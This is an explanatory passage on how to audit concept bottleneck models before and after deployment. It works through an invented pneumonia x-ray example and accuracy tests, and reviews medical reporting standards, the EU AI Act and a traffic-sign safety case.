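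The second study asked people to tell two species of sparrow apart. The task was unfamiliar, but its concepts, such as a striped chest, were easier to check. Across the two studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that a CBM improves on a bare prediction only when people find the task difficult, can identify the concepts easily and actively use the controls. The last condition is the least certain, because people chose whether to use the controls, and those who did may simply have been more careful.

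In all four experiments, participants could judge the concepts from the image, email or cards in front of them. The results therefore support interventions on concepts like the striped chest, but they do not show how people would use a model that required them to enter a laboratory value.

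## How to audit such a model before and after deployment

An audit of a CBM should establish how accurate the model will be in use and whether its displayed concepts are the reasons for its answers. The figures developers usually publish can leave both unclear. After their work on the bird benchmark, Saralajew and colleagues recommend using task and concept accuracy as supporting evidence when evaluating new CBM designs, not as the main basis.

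In an invented example, a hospital is considering a CBM that uses a pneumonia patient's x-ray from arrival to predict whether the patient will get worse within three days. Half of the patients in the hospital's past records got worse within that time. The developer trained the encoder and the predictor together, so the encoder could adjust its concept scores to improve the prediction.

### A record for every concept

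Before measuring anything, the developer should write down where each concept label came from and whether anyone could supply the same fact in use.

| Concept | Who supplied the label | What they could see | When the fact is known | Who could supply it in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid patch in the lung | Radiologist | The arrival x-ray | On arrival | A radiologist, for every patient |
| More fluid than before | Program that reads reports | A report comparing the x-ray with earlier ones | On arrival, if earlier x-rays exist | A radiologist, for some patients |
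| Bacteria in the blood | Laboratory | A blood sample | One to five days later | Nobody in time |
| Frail patient | Nurse | The whole file, including the outcome | After discharge | A doctor, without knowing the outcome |

Only the label for the solid patch is based entirely on what the model receives. The blood result arrives too late for anyone to enter it, so a test that supplies it doesn't match any real use of the model. The nurse knew which patients had got worse, so "frail" may partly record the outcome. If an AI model supplied the labels, the developer should also record what that model received, including whether it was given the answer.

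The record depends on people's honesty and memory, and an entry such as "radiologist" could mean someone who had the patient's file open. The record also can't show how much the x-ray reveals about a fact the labelers learned elsewhere. Having blinded readers relabel a sample from the arrival x-ray alone helps with both problems.

### Four accuracy figures

The developer should then measure accuracy in four ways on the same held-out patients, so that differences between the figures don't come from differences between patients. The invented results are:

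| Measurement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deployment-condition accuracy: the full model, given only the x-ray | 78% |
| True-concept accuracy: the label predictor, given the recorded concepts | 90% |
| No-concept baseline, given only the x-ray | 78% |
| The full model, retrained on shuffled concept labels and given only the x-ray | 77% |

**Deployment-condition accuracy** comes first because it describes the model that the hospital would use. The test exposes a model that needs an input nobody will have, but it doesn't show why a model's predictions are correct. The developer should also check calibration, because a label predictor that learned from laboratory results may be overconfident when it receives predicted results instead. Park checks calibration for bird concepts by measuring the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The gap was 2.4 percentage points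 for a CBM with yes-or-no concepts and 1.1 for Park's model.

**True-concept accuracy** is 90% here, 12 points higher than the hospital should expect in deployment. The gap alone doesn't show whether the encoder is weak or the x-ray lacks the facts, but the record can help to distinguish them. Suppose the developer corrects only the solid patch, the one concept that a radiologist can supply for every patient, and accuracy rises from 78% to 79%. Gaining the other 11 points would then require an earlier x-ray, a blood result or the nurse's judgment after discharge. A small gap doesn't prove that the model is sound, because concept leakage can raise deployment-condition accuracy until the gap disappears.

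A label predictor trained jointly or sequentially may do badly on recorded concepts only because it learned from predicted ones. The developer should also train a new label predictor on the recorded concepts. If the new predictor does much better, the recorded concepts contain more information than the original could use.

Comparing the CBM with a **no-concept baseline** shows whether the concepts raise or lower accuracy. The baseline should use the same kind of network and the same x-rays, and get as much training and tuning as the CBM. A model that doctors can read would be worth having even if it were only as accurate as the baseline. But this comparison can't show whether the CBM's answers depend on its concepts.

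The **shuffled-label run** tests that dependence. As in Park's experiment, the developer gives each training x-ray another random patient's concept labels and retrains the whole model. The encoder's score for "solid patch" is now unrelated to solid patches, yet the model is right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its answers must come from other information that leaks through the scores.

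Training with correct concept labels therefore makes the model one point more accurate than training with shuffled labels, which make the concepts meaningless, and no more accurate than the baseline. The one-point difference may be due to chance. If there are 1,000 test patients, and for 10% of them one model is right and the other is wrong, the margin of error on the difference is about two points.

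This is also why the displayed reasons deserve little trust. A doctor who sees "solid patch: yes" beside a correct warning will naturally assume the patch led to the warning, but a model with no information about patches gives almost as many correct warnings. The correctly trained model's scores may still match what radiologists see, which the developer can check by measuring concept accuracy. But a match wouldn't show that the solid patch determined the warning.

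If accuracy with shuffled labels had been 52%, the conclusion would be more favorable, because the model would match the baseline while depending on its concept labels for that accuracy. That wouldn't prove that the labels describe the x-ray, since a label that contains the outcome, as "frail" may, would also pass this test. Shuffling labels only among patients with the same outcome can expose that problem.

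Concept labels may still help when x-rays are scarce, which the developer can check by repeating the comparison with fewer of them.

### Testing the displayed reasons

*Probes on the displayed scores* test whether a reader has enough information to reproduce the model's answer. The probe should receive exactly what the doctor's screen shows. If the screen shows yes or no for four concepts, there are only 16 possible displays, so the auditor can check directly whether patients with the same display get the same answer. If they often don't, the answer depends on something the doctor can't see, such as the decimals of the scores.

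For longer lists of concepts, the auditor can train a simple classifier to predict the model's answer from the display. If the classifier fails, it may be too simple, so a more flexible one is worth trying. If it succeeds, the display is enough to reproduce the answer, but the displayed concepts may still be false. For example, a bird model would pass if it recognized the species and filled in that species' usual concepts, even if some were wrong for that particular bird.

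*Removal of the evidence* tests whether a concept score depends on the right part of the image. A radiologist outlines the solid patch, and blurring it should lower the raw score much more than blurring an area of the same size elsewhere. But a blurred x-ray looks unnatural, which may itself change the score. Some concepts also have no clear location. Nobody can say which part of the x-ray to blur for "bacteria in the blood", which is a good reason not to display it as a finding.

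Saralajew and colleagues treat this dependence as necessary for useful corrections. If the score for "curved beak" follows the appearance of the whole bird, the label predictor learns to use the score as evidence of the species. A user who inspects the beak and corrects the score then enters a value with a different meaning from the one the predictor learned.

### What an outside auditor can check

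An outside auditor may have access to the model but not to the laboratory results or the nurse's notes. The auditor can still measure the model's accuracy under deployment conditions, using x-rays and outcomes from other patients. If that accuracy is 78% and the developer advertises 90%, the auditor should ask whether the model was given recorded concepts in the test that produced the 90%, although a difference between the patients could also explain the gap.

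An auditor needs only the displayed scores to run probes, and can run the removal test with a radiologist's help. Blinded readers can label concepts that are visible on the x-ray. For a model with many possible answers, the auditor can also count the different concept lists it displays. If there is little more than one list per answer, the model may be recognizing the answer first and then looking up the concepts.

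A no-concept baseline doesn't need concept labels, so a hospital with enough x-rays and outcomes can train its own. But if the hospital has fewer x-rays than the developer had, its baseline will be weaker and make the CBM look better than it is.

The auditor needs the recorded labels to calculate true-concept accuracy, repeat the shuffled-label run and compute leakage scores that compare predictions with labels. The auditor also needs them to check whether the model predicts "bacteria in the blood" correctly and whether the nurse knew the outcomes. If privacy rules prevent the developer from sharing the labels, the developer could run the auditor's program on them and return only the results. The auditor should choose the test patients and the shuffle, but would still have to trust that the developer used the real labels.

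### Checking concepts after launch

After launch, the true value of a concept may arrive late. Suppose 20% of patients have bacteria in their blood, and the encoder is right for 60% of them and for 90% of the others. Its concept accuracy is then

$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 84\%.$$

If the laboratory reports positive results after one day and negative results after five, only positive results are available on the second day, and accuracy appears to be 60%. To avoid this false alarm, the hospital should save each score when the model produces it, group patients by prediction date, and wait until all the results for that date are in before calculating accuracy.

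With few true values, monitoring can detect only large changes. The margin of error for an accuracy of $A$ measured on $n$ random patients is about $1.96\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. At 84% accuracy, that is 10 percentage points for 50 patients and about 2 for 1,000. A clinic that gets 50 results a month would notice a large drop, but would need to combine several months of results before concluding that accuracy has fallen by five points.

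Selective testing is a harder problem because more results don't fix it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients look seriously ill, and doctors order blood tests for 160 of them but for only 40 of the other 800. The encoder is right for 60% of the patients who look seriously ill and 90% of the rest, so its accuracy over all patients is again 84%. Among those tested, it is right for 96 of the 160 and 36 of the 40, so its accuracy is only 66%.

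The hospital can correct for this by giving more weight to patients who were unlikely to get a test. If patient $i$ had a probability $\pi_i$ of getting one, the estimate for all $N$ patients is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{tested}} \frac{\mathbb{1}[\hat{c}_i = c_i]}{\pi_i} = \frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{96}{0.8} + \frac{36}{0.05}\right) = 84\%.$$

The numerator is 1 if the encoder was right about that patient and 0 if it was wrong. Each of the 40 tested patients who didn't look seriously ill stands for 20 patients, so one more error among them would lower the estimate by two points.

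This correction works only if every kind of patient has some chance of being tested and the hospital knows what influenced the decision to test. If doctors follow hunches that they don't record, the estimate may still be wrong. The model can also make the problem worse, because if doctors stop testing patients for whom it predicts "no bacteria", nobody will discover the infections it misses.

For concepts that are visible on the x-ray, a radiologist could avoid the problem by reading 20 randomly chosen x-rays a week without seeing the model's scores. A random sample is harder to justify for concepts that need a blood test, because it would mean taking extra blood from patients just to check a model. Doctors' corrections are a poor substitute for a random sample, because doctors choose which scores to change and sometimes change them only to see how the model responds.

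The hospital can also monitor the scores without any true values. If the share of patients with a predicted solid patch jumps from 30% to 50% after the hospital buys a new scanner, the hospital should investigate. The jump could come from a change in the patients or in the encoder's errors, and the predictions could be wrong even if the share stays steady.

### What existing standards ask

Two widely used guides for medical prediction models cover inputs and outcomes in detail but don't mention concept labels. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) gives reviewers 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Both sets include a question on whether the predictors were "available at the time the model was intended to be used". *PROBAST+AI* defines a predictor as an input, so the pneumonia model passes because the x-ray is available. The question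 doesn't cover labels that the developer used only in training. The 90% figure would fail, however, because the recorded concepts are inputs to the label predictor in that test.

Another question is whether people assessed the predictors without knowing the outcome. Applying it to concept labels exposes the problem with the nurse's judgment of frailty. But a reviewer might instead treat each concept as an outcome that the encoder predicts, and use the *PROBAST+AI* question about whether people assessed outcomes without using the predictors. The radiologist's label for the solid patch would then fail, because it was read from the x-ray, and the blood test would pass. This is the wrong result for a CBM, because the encoder can learn the radiologist's label from the x-ray but not the blood test result.

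Moons and colleagues also separate the quality of a model's development from the risk of bias in its evaluation. For a CBM, labels that depend on missing facts are a weakness in development, but an evaluation that uses only the x-ray can still measure the model's accuracy fairly. They define data leakage more narrowly than is usual in machine learning, counting only development data that end up in the evaluation.

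In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) provide a checklist of what a paper about a prediction model should report, and stress that it doesn't measure the model's quality. For both predictors and outcomes, the checklist covers how and when people assessed them, the assessors' qualifications and any blinding. Reporting these items for each concept would fill in most of the record above. Developers should also report how to handle unavailable inputs and, if users must interact with the model, what expertise they need, which is relevant to corrections. But the checklist has no item for intermediate labels, so a paper could follow it fully and still leave out where its concept labels came from.

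The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their data, inform the organizations that deploy the system and allow for human oversight. According to Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, the data duties cover annotation and labelling, as well as assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Under this provision, a provider could document whether the label "more fluid than before" means a change between two x-rays or a sign visible on a single x-ray.

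The European Commission's *Annex 4* adds that the technical documentation must describe, where relevant, the origin of the training data and how it was labeled. The documentation must also assess the oversight measures the system needs, including technical measures to help deployers interpret its output, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Displaying concepts is an obvious way to provide this help. But these provisions on data and documentation don't require labelers to work from the same information as the model, or users to be able to supply the concepts it displays.

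The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed providers' duties for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, because the supporting standards were late. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems covered by product-safety law. The National Law Review lists medical devices in the product-safety group, so the later date would apply to the pneumonia model if it is sold as a high-risk medical device.

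Two provisions could weaken the duties for such a device. A provider that has put a type of system on the market before the duties begin can keep selling that type without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. The Commission can also limit specific duties on data, transparency and oversight where product law gives at least equivalent protection, and it must specify these cases by August 2, 2027. Providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027. That guidance would be a good place to mention concept accuracy and selective testing.

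### A safety case for reading traffic signs

Standards for road vehicles require manufacturers to present a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation* (Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues, 2024) presents one for a CBM that classifies traffic signs for an automated car. The car must hand control back to the driver when it reaches roadworks on a highway, so the most dangerous error is to miss a roadwork sign.

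The researchers described 43 kinds of German traffic sign with 43 concepts, such as "red border", "triangular" and "construction site". Over 50 training runs, the CBM classified an average of 97.34% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.06% for a no-concept baseline, so it made nearly three times as many errors. They argue that the concepts compensate for this by letting developers write more detailed safety requirements, such as how often the model must detect the triangular shape of a roadwork sign. Developers can also check the concepts against rules while the car is driving, and analyze errors more closely.

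To test whether the concepts match the answers, they compared the two on 12,630 images.

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sign right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Sign wrong | 0 | 285 |

The zero that Costa de Araujo and colleagues interpret as evidence that the model is coherent would be just as likely if the encoder recognized the whole sign and then filled in its concept list. They gave every sign of the same kind the same list, as in the bird benchmark, and a completely correct list identifies the sign. Rounding the concepts to yes or no, which they did to prevent leakage, doesn't rule out that the encoder recognized the sign first.

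The researchers' rules for use on the road require a sign to have exactly one main color and one shape, and at most one border color, three numbers and three symbols. When the model mistook a priority-road sign for "no entry", these rules caught the error because the model had detected no color or shape. But they miss some other errors. In one degraded image, the model got seven concepts wrong and described an ice warning as a blue, round sign with an arrow, which breaks no rule.

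The best CBM missed only one roadwork sign. It detected the white background, red border and triangular shape, but not the construction symbol, and so classified the sign as "yield". That combination of features also satisfies every rule, so the proposed monitor would have missed the error that matters most for this car.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues also propose measuring an error's severity by the number of wrong concepts. By that measure, the missed roadwork sign is the mildest possible error, with one wrong concept, and the ice warning is much worse. The count can help developers find strange images in a test set, but it doesn't measure danger. The car also can't calculate it on the road, where the true concepts are unknown.

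Class-level labels suit traffic signs because signs of the same kind share a standard design. The labels are therefore usually right about the sign itself, even if dirt or shadow hides part of it in the image. The researchers acknowledge that correlated concepts make it hard to tell what the model has learned, that concepts for pedestrians would be harder to define, and that the encoder is still a black box.

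Developers could swap the full lists of concept labels between kinds of sign and retrain the encoder. Shuffling labels among images of the same kind of sign would change nothing, because those labels are already identical. If the encoder learns to output "octagonal" for roadwork signs as accurately as it learned "triangular", high concept accuracy is no evidence that it detects shapes. Developers could test this more directly by editing the images. They could erase the construction symbol from a roadwork sign and check that only the score for that symbol falls. They could also put the symbol on a round sign and check that the model detects both "round" and "construction site".
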